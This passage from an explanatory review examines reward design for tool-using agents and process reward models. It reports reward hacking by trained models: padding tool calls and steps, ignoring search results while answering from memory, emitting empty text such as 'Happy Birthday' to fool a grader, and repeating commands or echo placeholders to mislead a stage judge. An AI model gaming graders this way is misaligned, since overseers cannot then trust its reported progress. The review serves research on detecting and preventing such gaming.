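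Agents may keep making extra tool calls after the bonus for them has ended. On questions that required searching an encyclopaedia, models trained with this method made about 14 calls each, which Qin and colleagues attribute to the encouragement early in training. The searching did no obvious harm, as the smaller of the two models still scored about two points higher on average than Search-R1, an established search agent. On ALFWorld's household chores, adding the bonus to the rest of the method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate from 77.3% to 88.9% but lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's from 90.6% to 85.2%. The larger model may not have needed the encouragement.

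Where the number of necessary calls is known, a designer can charge for the excess. Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, do this at IBM, after noting that rewards for recall encourage agents to make too many calls. For a task that needs m calls, the budget B is m plus half of m, rounded up. An agent that makes n calls pays a penalty of

0.5 × max(0, n − B)/B

A task that needs four calls has a budget of six, so making twelve calls incurs a penalty of 0.5. The penalty has a weight of 0.15 in the total reward, so it subtracts only 0.075. Completing one more of four required steps adds 0.125. By these two terms alone, an agent gains from six surplus calls if they complete one missing step. The reward also rises with the share of calls that use a listed tool, which makes random guessing less worthwhile.

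To test the budget, Abdelaziz and colleagues retrained one model, Qwen3-4B, with parts of the reward missing. Removing the penalty lowered its score by 4.0 points on BFCL Multi-Turn, a test of function calling over several turns, and by 1.7 points or less on two other benchmarks. Keeping the penalty but cutting the budget to exactly the number of necessary calls lowered scores more, by 6.6 points on BFCL Multi-Turn and 3.1 on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. The third benchmark showed a small gain. They explain the drops by saying that complex tasks require some exploratory calls, which a tight budget penalizes.

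This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. In a separate test, the same model's score on BFCL Multi-Turn fell by 6.4 points when Abdelaziz and colleagues used a different model to generate the training data, and they describe that test's results as within noise. By that standard, a 6.6-point drop doesn't show much.

### An agent that stopped using its tool

Penalizing tool calls can also discourage them too much. In *S1-VL*, ScienceOne AI (2026) trained a model to answer questions about scientific images. The model can write Python code to crop or enlarge part of an image, which helps with small details. To discourage needless crops, the developers gave it a reward of 0.5 for a correct answer, up to 0.3 for consistency and up to 0.2 for efficient tool use. A run with no calls or one call got the full 0.2. Further calls reduced that amount, and the model learned never to use the tool.

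The efficiency score didn't reward the agent for making a call, and the consistency score discouraged calls. If a run included a crop, half of its consistency score depended on whether the last crop showed enough to answer the question. A run without a crop skipped this check and could get full marks for its reasoning alone.

ScienceOne AI then changed the reward. Making no calls now scores zero for efficiency, a single call gets full marks, and the score declines to zero at eight calls. The weight of efficiency fell to 0.1, and any run with at least one call gets a bonus of 0.1. For a correct answer with sound reasoning, the two formulas give these totals:

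| Tool use | Original reward | Revised reward |
|---|---|---|
| No call | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| One crop that shows the answer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One useless crop | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The original reward gave the agent an incentive to avoid the crop tool, because a crop could only lose points. The revised reward removes that incentive by scoring even a useless crop higher than no crop, including on questions where the whole image is clear. Eight calls that end in a good crop earn 0.90, which is also more than answering directly.

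ScienceOne AI reports that the reward rose more steadily after the change and that the model no longer abandoned the tool. A reward curve can't show whether the crops were useful, but the model's accuracy on HRBench-4K, a test with high-resolution images, rose from 86.40% to 91.38% in this last stage of training. That suggests many of the crops were useful, although the stage also rewarded correct answers directly, which may explain some of the gain.

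A model can also learn to make pointless calls by imitating its training examples. Before the reinforcement learning, ScienceOne AI removed image operations from training examples where they contributed nothing to the solution. A version trained without this step used the tool more often when it didn't need to, and scored 51.35 instead of 58.40 on a medical image benchmark.

### Calls whose results don't matter

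An agent can make a single, correctly formatted call and ignore what comes back. It will still pass any limit on the number of calls, and if the call is on the list, it will pass a precision test too. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this tool-call hacking and defines it as a policy earning high rewards by making well-formed calls and giving correct answers, while its reasoning and actions do not causally depend on what the tools return.

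The answers can be correct because the model may remember them from training. An outcome measure therefore won't reveal the problem on questions the model can answer from memory, and the agent may make up answers to other questions. Ma and colleagues limit the term to search and other retrieval tools. Mistakes are easier to see when an agent uses a calculator or runs code.

They name two symptoms. The agent may fall back on one tool or a fixed pattern of calls, or its reasoning and answers may stay the same when somebody changes the tool's results. Only the second tests the definition directly, because one tool could be the best choice for most questions.

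Ma and colleagues tested DeepResearcher, a research agent trained with rewards for correct format and correct answers, by replacing the content of its search results with the single word "content". In the example they print, the agent carried on as if it had found the information. They say this happened consistently but don't report how often.

The training method Proof-of-Use makes the agent declare after each retrieval whether the results were helpful and, if so, which documents it relied on. A program checks that the declaration has the right form and that the cited documents exist. An agent could pass this check by citing documents at random, so a second reward tests whether the declaration depends on the documents' content.

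For this test, the training program picks one step of the run. If the agent labeled the results helpful, the program replaces the cited documents with text on an unrelated topic and measures how much the probability of "yes" falls. A drop from 0.9 to 0.2 earns 0.7, and no change earns nothing. If the agent labeled the results unhelpful, the program swaps one document for an invented passage that seems relevant, and the agent earns more if "yes" becomes more likely. Testing two steps per run instead of one made training more stable and improved the final results.

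The last part of the reward is for the answer. At first, it mostly depends on whether a language model judges that the cited documents support the answer. As the agent improves, the weight shifts to whether the answer is correct.

Ma and colleagues compared the agent trained with Proof-of-Use to a version of DeepResearcher that had the same tools and the usual rewards. A language model graded the answers on seven sets of questions, and the Proof-of-Use agent's share of correct answers was 4.2 to 10.6 percentage points higher. It also beat every other agent in the comparison on this measure. When Ma and colleagues scored the answers by word overlap with a reference answer, other agents did better on three of the seven sets.

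DeepResearcher with the larger set of tools made 94.6% of its calls to web search and 3.2% to the browser that opens the pages found, while the Proof-of-Use agent divided its calls more evenly. In another test, with biomedical questions, Ma and colleagues added a tool that was useless for the task. The original DeepResearcher's score on one set of questions fell from 38.9 to 31.8, while the Proof-of-Use agent's score fell from 45.6 to 43.9.

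These results show that the new agent is better at research, but the reason is less clear. Its training began with examples written by GPT-5, a much stronger model, which may account for part of its lead. The examples can't account for all of it, because a model trained on them alone answered 45.5% of questions correctly on HotpotQA, one of the seven sets, compared with 67.2% after the full training.

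It is also unclear how much tool-call hacking remains. The swap test rewards the agent for changing its verdict on the documents, but not for changing its answer. An agent could judge every document properly and still answer from memory. If its memory is right, the documents will support the answer anyway. To rule this out, Ma and colleagues would have to swap the documents in finished runs and report how often the final answer changes, for agents trained with and without Proof-of-Use.

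## Grading each step of the work

A process reward model can grade an agent's work without a list of correct calls. It reads a task and the steps so far and gives each step a score, such as the probability that the step is correct. Some of these models output only a number, while others, called judges, are language models that write out a check of each step before giving a verdict. Most research on process reward models concerns mathematics, where a step is a line or short paragraph of a solution.

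### Sound work and lucky answers

The case for grading steps goes back to two papers on mathematical reasoning, *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) and *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). Rewarding only the final answer also reinforces bad reasoning that happens to reach the correct one. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes. It gets 1/4, which is correct, so training on answers alone makes it more likely to cross out digits again. A grader that reads the steps can mark this one as wrong. It can also give credit for nine sound steps before an error in the tenth, while an outcome reward would treat all ten as failures.

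How often luck produces a correct result depends partly on how many results are possible. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares mathematics problems with a task in which a model critiques two responses and picks the better one. Correct answers in mathematics hardly ever came with invalid reasoning, but flawed critiques accompanied 26% of correct choices by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% of those by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One model rightly preferred the first of two answers about the French Revolution, but only for its structure. It called both answers factually correct, although a human reviewer had found historical errors in the second. Wang and colleagues counted a critique as flawed if it differed too much from the human one, so some of these critiques may have made valid points that the reviewer left out.

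A coding agent that must pass hidden tests is probably closer to the mathematics case, which would make lucky success a weak reason to grade its steps. A better reason is that its runs are long. When an outcome reward gives a run of sixty turns a single score, it is hard to tell which turns helped.

### How padding changes the score

A designer who wants one score for a whole solution needs a rule for combining the step scores, and that rule determines whether padding raises the overall score. For example, a solution might have four steps scored 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, so the third is probably wrong. An agent could then add six trivial steps, such as restating the question, that score 0.95 each.

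| Rule | Four steps | With six trivial steps added |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.9 | 8.6 |
| Mean | 0.725 | 0.86 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.146 | 0.107 |

The solution is no better than before, but the sum of its step scores has almost tripled. The mean rises too, because the trivial steps score above the old average. The minimum stays the same, and the product falls a little with each step that scores below 1.

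Rules that resist padding can still reward an agent for doing very little. A run that takes one safe step and stops would score 0.9 by the mean, the minimum or the product, well above the score of the four-step solution.

These weaknesses matter less when people only use the scores to pick the best of several finished solutions. According to *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), earlier work typically ranked solutions by their lowest step score, which worked better than a majority vote among the answers. The weaknesses matter more in training, where the model can change how it writes its steps to suit the grader.

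### Solutions that grow and shrink

Human grading is expensive: the dataset behind *Let's Verify Step by Step* needed 800,000 labels for 12,000 problems. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, replaced the human graders with a language model that checks each solution 16 times, followed by a majority vote on each step. They used the resulting labels to train a process reward model, and used that model in turn to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, with several reward formulas. One formula was

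reward = 0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y

Here n is the number of steps, k is the number the grader marks correct, and y is 1 if the grader accepts the whole solution and 0 otherwise.

The first term is a mean, so padding can raise it. Suppose the grader rejects a 19-step solution because one step is wrong. If the model splits the easy steps to make 39 in total, the share of correct steps rises from 94.7% to 97.4% and the reward rises by about 0.011. The training method divides the differences in reward among 16 attempts at a problem by their spread, so even this tiny gain matters when the grader rejects all 16, as the bonus for tool calls does when every attempt fails.

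The number of steps rose steadily during training. The model solved one problem in 19 steps early on and in 39 steps later, when it spread simple additions over several steps. This formula led to the lowest accuracy of the four that Rahman and colleagues compared.

Another formula divided each step's score by the number of steps in the solution. The model responded by putting its entire solution into a single step, since one correct step out of one earns full marks.

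Grading steps also helped in these experiments. In the setup that scored highest across all six mathematics benchmarks, the grader checked every step in writing, but the reward depended only on its final verdict. The trained model averaged 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for a model trained on the known correct answers. However, this reward worked only with strict format rules, including a single final answer per response. Without them, the model learned to append an unrelated problem that it could solve. The grader gave these responses full marks, and accuracy on the real problems fell to almost zero.

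Padding can also be repetition. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two existing types of process reward model and measured how much the outputs repeated the same sequences of words. The reward rose quickly and repetition nearly reached the maximum on their scale, while accuracy fell.

### Crediting the weakest step

Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with its own reward plus all the rewards that follow (the sum rule from the table). In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a response had three planning steps followed by six steps of a flawed solution. The planning steps scored well and the solution steps scored badly, so training made planning more likely and solving less likely. The model could raise its reward by planning and never attempting the solution.

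With the sum rule, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model averaged about 30 on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5 before training. Adding a reward for correct answers on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

Their alternative, PURE, uses the minimum score. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get nothing. In the four-step example, the first three steps get 0.2 each, while the fourth and any trivial steps added at the end get 0. The software approximates this by giving low scores much larger weights. With the weights Cheng and colleagues chose, the six trivial steps would raise the total only from 0.202 to 0.204.

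PURE trained stably for more than 200 steps without known answers, and its best checkpoint averaged 49.3, slightly better than the 48.3 from training on known answers alone. But at step 270 the process reward rose while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. The same thing happened in every experiment that relied on process rewards alone. Finding the best checkpoint requires an outcome measure.

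Cheng and colleagues describe three ways in which their models exploited process rewards:

- The model plans and never solves the problem, as happened under the sum rule.
- The model writes one extremely long step. This came from a method of comparing attempts that penalised solutions with more steps, and a different comparison fixed it.
- The model writes "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The grader reads from left to right, so it scores a harmless sentence without knowing that no solution will follow.

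The last of these ended the PURE runs. The minimum rule can't prevent it, because a response with one harmless step has no weak step to lower its score. Such a response to a math problem is like an agent that reads one file and stops.

PURE worked better when Cheng and colleagues added a reward for correct answers on 800 of the 8,000 training problems. Training was stable, and the average score rose to 53.3. Almost all of this improvement came from one small benchmark, AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5. The average over the other four benchmarks rose by only 0.6 points, so the experiment is better evidence for stability than for accuracy.

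A reward for correct answers doesn't rule out empty activity either. In another run, with process rewards at twice their usual weight, a few long and highly repetitive responses happened to contain correct answers and earned full reward. The model learned to repeat itself, and training collapsed within five updates.

### A video editor that kept gathering evidence

Agents can fill a run with useless steps more easily than a model solving a maths problem, because their tools always offer something else to look at. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained an agent to edit film trailers, using 797 tasks made from 49 films and their released trailers. There were four types of task:

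- Content Selection, choosing the shots for a stretch of the trailer;
- Narrative Sequencing, putting the chosen shots in order;
- Rough Cut, deciding where each shot starts and ends;
- Fine Cut, adding dialogue, music and transitions and producing the finished video.

The agent ran on Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that takes in text and images. It could look at frames, analyse audio and run commands, and it had to save its result to a file within 100 turns. Fixed rules, a judge or both then scored that file, depending on the task.

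A different judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, graded each turn three times, and the average became the process score. A turn earned 1 for new information relevant to the task, a verified correction, or an edit that advanced the work. It earned 0 for routine file operations and unchanged checks, and −1 for errors and persistent repetition.

For turn t of attempt i, the training signal was

A(i, t) = A_out(i) + λ × A_proc(i, t)

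The first term compares the attempt's final result with those of other attempts at the same task, and is the same for every turn. The second compares the turn's process score with the scores of other attempts at the same turn number. The weight λ was 0.5.

Zhao and colleagues trained each version for 50 updates and tested it four times on 81 tasks from six films that they had kept out of training:

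| Training | Overall score | Fine Cut score | Turns per run | Tool calls per run | Runs cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 41.7 | 61.4 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 45.1 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
| With process reward, fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 82.4 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| With process reward, weight reduced to zero | 0.447 | 0.293 | 56.9 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising during training, but the outcome reward fell after update 30. Late in training, the agent kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. It made three times as many tool calls as the agent trained on outcomes alone, and 44.1% of its runs ended because they used up a budget. On Content Selection, it scored 0.482, compared with 0.657 for the untrained model and 0.478 for selecting every available shot.

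This happened even though the judge's instructions gave no credit for unchanged checks and penalised repetition. Each process score also affected only its own turn, so the agent could not build up a larger total by taking more turns. One likely reason is that the agent didn't need to repeat itself. Film footage contains a huge number of frames, and a new frame can count as new information even if the agent already knows enough to decide. The agent viewed 143.6 images per run, compared with 84.2 for the agent trained on outcomes alone. The rule against repetition also applied only when the same command produced the same output in three consecutive turns.

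The process reward may even have discouraged the agent from finishing. Suppose that at turn 30, seven of eight attempts look at new frames and score 1. The eighth saves its answer and scores 0, because the judge treats this as a routine file operation. Comparing the scores at that turn gives the eighth attempt about −2.5 and the others about +0.35. With λ at 0.5, the attempt that finished loses more than 1.2 on that turn, and only a much better result than the others' could make up for it. Zhao and colleagues don't report how the judge scored such turns, so this is a guess.

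Fine Cut was the exception, as even the fixed process reward worked better there than training with outcomes alone. Its runs were the longest and mixed good and bad turns the most. When the judge graded the untrained model's turns, 16.7% of those on Fine Cut were positive and 35.8% negative, compared with 55.3% and 8.7% on Content Selection. An outcome reward treats all the turns in a run alike, so a process reward should help most when runs mix good and bad turns, and it did help most on Fine Cut.

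Zhao and colleagues kept this benefit by phasing the process reward out. They held λ at 0.5 until update 20, then lowered it steeply, to 0.0625 at update 25 and zero at update 30, after which only the outcome counted. The share of runs cut off fell to 6.2%, and the Fine Cut score rose to 0.293, 45% higher than with training on outcomes alone. On the other three tasks, the two methods scored about the same.

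Some of the extra activity continued after the reward for it ended. The final agent still made almost twice as many tool calls as the one trained on outcomes alone. The extra calls may be worthwhile on Fine Cut, but on Rough Cut the agent averaged 54 turns instead of 38 and scored slightly lower.

The remedy also depends on reducing the weight at the right time. Zhao and colleagues chose that time after seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong, which they could see only because they had an outcome reward to compare with. They trained each version once, so another training run might have gone wrong at a different point. The size of the Fine Cut gain is also uncertain, because it comes from one training run per version and 26 tasks. The increase in the share of runs cut off, from 0.3% to 44.1%, is too large for the choice of test tasks to explain.

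### Rewarding progress itself

A judge that rewards new information can't easily tell whether the agent still needs it. In 2024, Setlur and colleagues proposed a more direct way to reward steps in mathematical reasoning, based on how much each step changes the probability of success. *AgentPRM* (Xi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents and scores their steps by promise as well as progress.

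Let p(t) be the probability that a run will succeed, given its state after step t. The reward for step t is p(t) − p(t−1). If a coding agent's chance of fixing a bug rises from 30% to 60% when it finds the faulty line, finding the line earns 0.3. Reading the line again earns about nothing because it barely changes that chance. This is potential-based shaping, with the probability of success as the potential.

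The change in a single run also reflects luck. Suppose an agent's patch is correct with probability 0.8. The agent runs a reliable test before submitting in half of its attempts, and if the test fails, it repairs the patch half the time. Its chance of success is 0.8 without the test and 0.9 with it, so 0.85 on average before it chooses. If the test passes, the chance rises to 1 and the step scores 0.15. If the test fails, the chance drops to 0.5 and the step scores −0.35, even though the failure gives the agent a chance to repair the patch. Someone who looked only at that run would wrongly conclude that testing was harmful. Over many attempts, testing scores 0.05 on average, so the agent can still learn from training that it is useful.

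Zhang and colleagues use a related reward that tracks how likely a solution is to have stayed correct. Their model estimates h(t), the probability that step t makes the first fatal error, given that all earlier steps were sound. The probability that the solution is still on course after step t is

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

The reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)), which is the change in log S(t). It can never be positive, so extra steps can't raise the total. If the four steps from the earlier example have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 of being sound, the rewards add up to −1.93. Adding the six trivial steps, each with a probability of 0.95, lowers the total to −2.23.

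In their experiments, this reward avoided the runaway repetition that the other two process reward models produced. But S(t) can only stay the same or fall, so the formula rewards avoiding errors more than making progress. A step that finds the key idea earns at most zero, as does a harmless restatement of the question.

The direct way to estimate the probability of success from a given point in a run is to continue the run many times from there and count how often it succeeds. This takes a lot of computation. When the probability is near 50%, sixteen continuations give an estimate with a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of almost 18. A step that improves the chances by 10 points would be too small to detect reliably. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 2.5 points would take 800 continuations from each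 point. Even with only sixteen per turn, grading one 60-turn run would take 960 partial runs.

The method also requires a way to check success and to restore the exact situation after each step. Restoring it is easy if the agent has only edited a folder of code, which a developer can copy beforehand, but impossible if the agent has sent an email. The result also depends on which agent continues the run. Most steps would appear to make no difference if that agent is so capable that it may succeed from almost any point, or so weak that it may fail from almost any point.

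Training a model to predict the probability takes fewer resources, but the prediction is then another proxy. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on solutions labeled with whether the final answer was correct and which step was the first wrong one. To test the effect of the second label, they used the model's scores to choose among solutions to problems from MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. With both labels, accuracy rose from 53.0% when choosing among 8 solutions to 56.6% when choosing among 128. Without labels for the first wrong step, the same increase in the number of solutions lowered accuracy from 47.0% to 38.2%.

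## Rewarding completed workflow stages

A designer can divide the work into stages and reward the agent for finishing each one, which is a middle option between grading every step and grading only the result. Sixteen reads complete only one stage of the earlier read, edit, test and submit process, so empty activity should raise this reward less than it raises a count of actions. Wang, Friedland and colleagues at Amazon Web Services and the University of Illinois tried this in *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026). Their agent solved more tasks, but it learned to pass stages by repeating itself unless they also penalised repeated and empty commands.

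### From a plan to graded stages

The method extends the checking system in *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). That system represents a workflow as a graph of stages, with arrows for the allowed moves between them. Each stage has an entry condition and an exit condition, both built from simple properties such as "this variable holds valid JSON". The conditions are written in Lean 4, a programming language that can also state and check mathematical proofs. Before a run starts, Lean can verify that each stage's entry condition follows from what the earlier stages are supposed to establish. This proof assumes that the language model completes every stage correctly, so the system also has to check the log of the actual run.

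The earlier system needed a workflow written in advance. In Lean4AgenticRL, the agent first explores the problem and writes its own plan. For a software bug, the plan lists the relevant files, the suspected cause, and the proposed repair and tests. After the agent carries out the plan, a larger language model translates it into stages with entry and exit conditions, and matches these stages to a general workflow so that different attempts at a task can be compared. For bug fixing, the general stages are exploring the code, reproducing the bug, fixing it, verifying the fix and creating the patch.

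A language model also assigns each step of the run to a stage. It uses the step and its neighbours to determine whether the agent stayed in the current stage, moved on, or went back along an allowed path. A stage earns +1 if its exit condition holds when the agent leaves it, and −1 otherwise.

Code checks the conditions that a program can decide. A judge checks the others, such as whether a script reproduces the reported failure or a change addresses the cause of the bug. The judge must cite evidence from the log for its verdict, and the agent's statement that the tests passed doesn't count as evidence that they ran.

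Lean's guarantee therefore covers only part of the process. Lean combines the individual properties correctly, but language models translate the plan, assign the steps to stages and judge many of the properties. To measure how often these models make errors, Wang and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.1 review 1,200 training runs. It found errors in 8.03% of the properties in the translated plans, 6.21% of the assignments of steps to stages and 4.84% of the stage rewards. The researchers checked 180 of these reviews themselves and disagreed with one.

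An error rate of about 5% is probably harmless if the errors are random, because they add noise without favouring any behaviour. But if an agent can reliably trigger a particular error, training can teach it to do so routinely, even if the error was rare at first.

### Passing a stage by repetition

One such error can occur when a condition requires repeated attempts to fix the code. An agent can run the same test command several times without changing anything, and the judge may mistake this for a series of real attempts. The condition is weak because it requires an activity. Repetition couldn't satisfy a condition about the state of the work, such as "this test now passes", unless the test was flaky.

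Wang and colleagues added a guard that penalises individual steps. It consists of six rules, which code can check without a judge:

- running the same shell command for the third time in a row;
- running commands that do nothing or only wait, such as `true`, `exit` or `sleep`;
- running shell commands that only print fixed text, for example with `echo`;
- running a script, in Python or another language, that only prints fixed text;
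- taking a step without any tool call before the end of the run;
- running a command again in the same stage without any action that changes the environment.

The guard can only take reward away. If it also gave points for steps that break no rule, the agent could collect them by taking more steps, as in the runs where each tool call earned a reward.

The last rule catches some useful repeats, as did the rule that Hu and colleagues used to detect repeated tests. The rules also miss some empty activity. An agent could apparently add a comment to a file before each rerun, or read a different irrelevant file at every step, without breaking any of them.

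### Computing the reward

The reward for a step starts with the outcome of the whole run, α, which is +1 if the run solves the task and −1 if it fails. The result of the step's stage, β, is also +1 or −1:

reward = α + w × β

The weight w is 0.5 in a successful run and 0.2 in a failed one. If the guard flags the step, the reward becomes −1, unless it was already lower. This gives the following rewards:

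| Step | Failed run | Successful run |
|---|---|---|
| In a passed stage | −0.8 | 1.5 |
| In a failed stage | −1.2 | 0.5 |
| Flagged, in a passed stage | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Flagged, in a failed stage | −1.2 | −1.0 |

In a successful run, a flagged step loses up to 2.5 points. In a failed run, it loses 0.2 points if the stage passed and nothing if the stage failed.

These rewards apply only if all attempts at a task fail or at least 75% succeed. For tasks in between, each step's reward is the outcome of its run, because Wang and colleagues consider that a good enough signal and want to limit the agent's chances to game the stage rewards. The guard is also off for these tasks. Steps in the planning phase are always rewarded only for the outcome, so the agent earns nothing directly for writing a plan with easy stages.

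Training then takes each step's reward, subtracts the average reward of all steps that the attempts took in the same general stage, and divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. If every attempt failed, α is −1 for all of them and cancels in the subtraction, so the entire signal comes from the stages and the guard.

For example, suppose two attempts at a task both fail, and each spends four steps on verifying its fix. One passes the stage and the other doesn't, so each step gets a reward of −0.8 in the first attempt and −1.2 in the second. The average is −1 and the standard deviation is 0.2. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation turns the rewards into +1 and −1. The division cancels the low weight of 0.2, so the judge's verdict counts in full.

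Suppose the first attempt passed only by running one test four times and misleading the judge. Without the guard, all four runs still get +1. With the guard, the last three have a reward of −1, and the average falls to −1.075. After the division, the first run gets about +2.0, the three repeats +0.5 and the steps of the other attempt −0.9. The repeats still end up positive because the penalty for failing the stage is larger than the penalty for being flagged.

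If the other attempt had passed the stage without repetition, the repeats would get about −1.3 and all other steps +0.8. The formula therefore discourages repetition most reliably when some attempts pass the stage without it. This is probably common with the 16 or 32 attempts per task used in these experiments, but it may not be on the hardest tasks. Longer stages at least bring no advantage in themselves, because training averages over an attempt's steps in each stage.

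### Training without the guard

To test whether the guard mattered, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen-3.5-9B, a small model, with and without it. They trained both versions for 30 steps on software tasks, with the same plans, stage rewards and other settings. On SWE-bench Verified, the untrained model solved 44.0% of the tasks, the version trained without the guard solved 49.4%, and the version trained with it solved 56.0%.

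The version without the guard ran 66.8% more repeated commands than the untrained model and made 18.7% more tool calls than the version with the guard. It learned to mislead the judge with `echo` commands, placeholders and repeated reads, which filled its context and lengthened its responses but did little to advance the task. With the guard, such commands almost disappeared.

This increase is good evidence of gaming, unlike the repetition that Hu and colleagues measured. The untrained model already repeated itself to some extent, and training that rewarded passed stages made it do so more. The agent still solved more tasks than before, so the stage reward was useful even though it no longer fully matched its goal. A manager who saw only the rise from 44.0% to 49.4% would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

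It is less certain how much of the increase comes from the stage reward, because Wang and colleagues don't report how often the model repeats commands after training on outcomes alone, and reinforcement learning may encourage repetition for other reasons. They also give no absolute counts, so the 66.8% increase could be a few more commands per run or dozens.

The 6.6-point gap between the two trained versions may have two causes. The guard stopped the agent from gaming the stage reward, but it also removed repetition that the untrained model had shown without any reward. Reducing repetition can help on its own, and Ledger helped agents by warning them about redundant commands. The comparison also rests on a single 9-billion-parameter model, with one training run per version. Each run lasted thirty steps, which may be too few for the agent to find subtler ways around the guard.

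### Stage rewards against outcomes alone

With the guard in place, stage rewards did better than outcome rewards alone. Using the same small model, the agent with stage rewards improved steadily over 30 training steps on software tasks. The agent trained on outcomes alone improved for 15 steps but was back near its starting level by step 20. On TerminalBench-2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents solve by typing commands, the agent with stage rewards also stayed ahead over 80 training steps.

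Because the outcome-only agent collapsed, the final gap may look larger than it would with a more stable baseline. But the collapse can't explain the early lead, because the agent with stage rewards passed the other's best result within its first 10 steps on software tasks. A more serious problem is that the methods differ in both the reward and what they compare. The outcome-only method compares whole attempts, while the other compares steps within the same stage. Wang and colleagues didn't test the reward and the comparison separately.

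The plans explain little of the improvement, since having the untrained model write one raised its score only from 42.4% to 44.0%. Longer training with the full method brought the small model to 64.2%. It also improved a 27-billion-parameter model from 83.0% to 84.2% on SWE-bench Verified and from 69.6% to 77.3% on TerminalBench-2.1. There were no comparable longer runs with outcome rewards alone, so these results show that the whole method works on strong models but not how much the stages contribute.

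### When the plan leaves something out

Wang and colleagues tracked one TerminalBench task throughout the larger model's training. The agent had to write a list of text replacements that turns any chess position with White to move into all the positions that White can legally reach.

| Training step | Steps in the run | Stages passed | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 2 of 8 | 1 of 4 |
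| 40 | 95 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 4 |
| 80 | 121 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 4 |
| 120 | 173 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 4 |

An outcome reward would score the first three runs equally as failures, but the stages show that the agent was improving. The runs also became much longer, apparently not from padding, since the log contains real repairs and tests. Part of the increase may come from the time limit, which rose from 7,200 seconds in the first run to 20,000 in the second.

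At step 80, the agent passed every stage after the first, including the final verification, but failed two of the four tests. Its solution allowed White to castle while in check, which is illegal in chess. This conformed to the agent's plan, which wrongly required only the right to castle and an empty path between king and rook. A stage reward has the same gaps as the plan it is based on, and only an outcome measure that doesn't depend on the plan will reveal them.

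The share of stages passed also depends on how the agent divides up its work. Between steps 80 and 120, the share rose from 83% to 100% because the agent had passed five stages under both plans, but the first plan had six stages and the second had five. The tests show that the work did improve in this case, but a less demanding plan could have produced the same rise.

The system also checks the passages that the judge quotes as evidence. At step 40 in this case, the judge approved one stage all three times it considered it, but the stage still earned −1 because the quoted passages came from later in the run or weren't visible in the judge's view of the stage. This check makes it harder for a stage to pass based on later work, though the agent may lose credit for work it really did.

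### A list of known exploits

The six rules target exploits that Wang and colleagues already knew about. They observed that hacking almost disappeared, but they were counting only the behaviours on this list, so the result doesn't rule out others. The higher score on hidden tests is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the list.

The Qwen Team (2026) argues in *The Verification Horizon* that no fixed reward stays effective as a model becomes more capable. The team trained a coding model with a monitor that penalised shortcuts such as looking up the original fix online. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent examined new runs for shortcuts the monitor didn't yet cover, and the team added the recurring ones to the monitor's list.

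On average over three versions of SWE-bench, training with this monitor reduced the share of tasks the model solved with a known shortcut from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share solved without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The monitor decided what counted as a shortcut, so these figures have the same weakness as the six rules. However, regular updates give an exploit less time to spread. The same approach could extend the guard in Lean4AgenticRL, for example with a rule against trivial edits between test runs.

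### Paying for changes in state

Another option is to design the reward so that repetition earns nothing. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies potential-based shaping to coding agents. When the potential was based only on passing tests, agents earned nothing for finding the faulty code, so the paper adds a second potential based on how many of the relevant files the agent has seen. The reference solution or the dataset shows which files are relevant.

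All the relevant files together are worth 0.05, split equally among them, while making all the target tests pass is worth 0.2. A file earns 20% of its share once its path appears in search results and the full share once the agent has seen its content, and this credit never falls. If there are four relevant files, opening one that no search had shown earns 0.0125, and opening it again earns nothing.

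An agent that breaks one of 100 previously passing tests loses 0.021 in reward, and it gets the same amount back when it repairs the test. Cui and colleagues also pass a fraction of each later gain or loss back to the steps before it, since a good edit often depends on an earlier search. With this adjustment, a step that breaks a test still loses 0.017 even if the agent repairs the test immediately.

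They add these amounts to the outcome signal without dividing them by their spread, so the rewards for reading files stay small when every attempt fails. Lean4AgenticRL, by contrast, magnifies its stage rewards then.

Cui and colleagues compared several ways of training the same model:

| Training | Verified: solved | Verified: turns per run | Pro: solved | Pro: turns per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
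| None | 53.6% | 79.6 | 30.8% | 85.8 |
| Outcome reward only | 58.2% | 113.5 | 33.9% | 111.6 |
| Outcome reward and a judge's scores | 60.5% | 117.3 | 36.6% | 120.6 |
| SWE-MILE | 63.8% | 81.8 | 39.3% | 78.4 |

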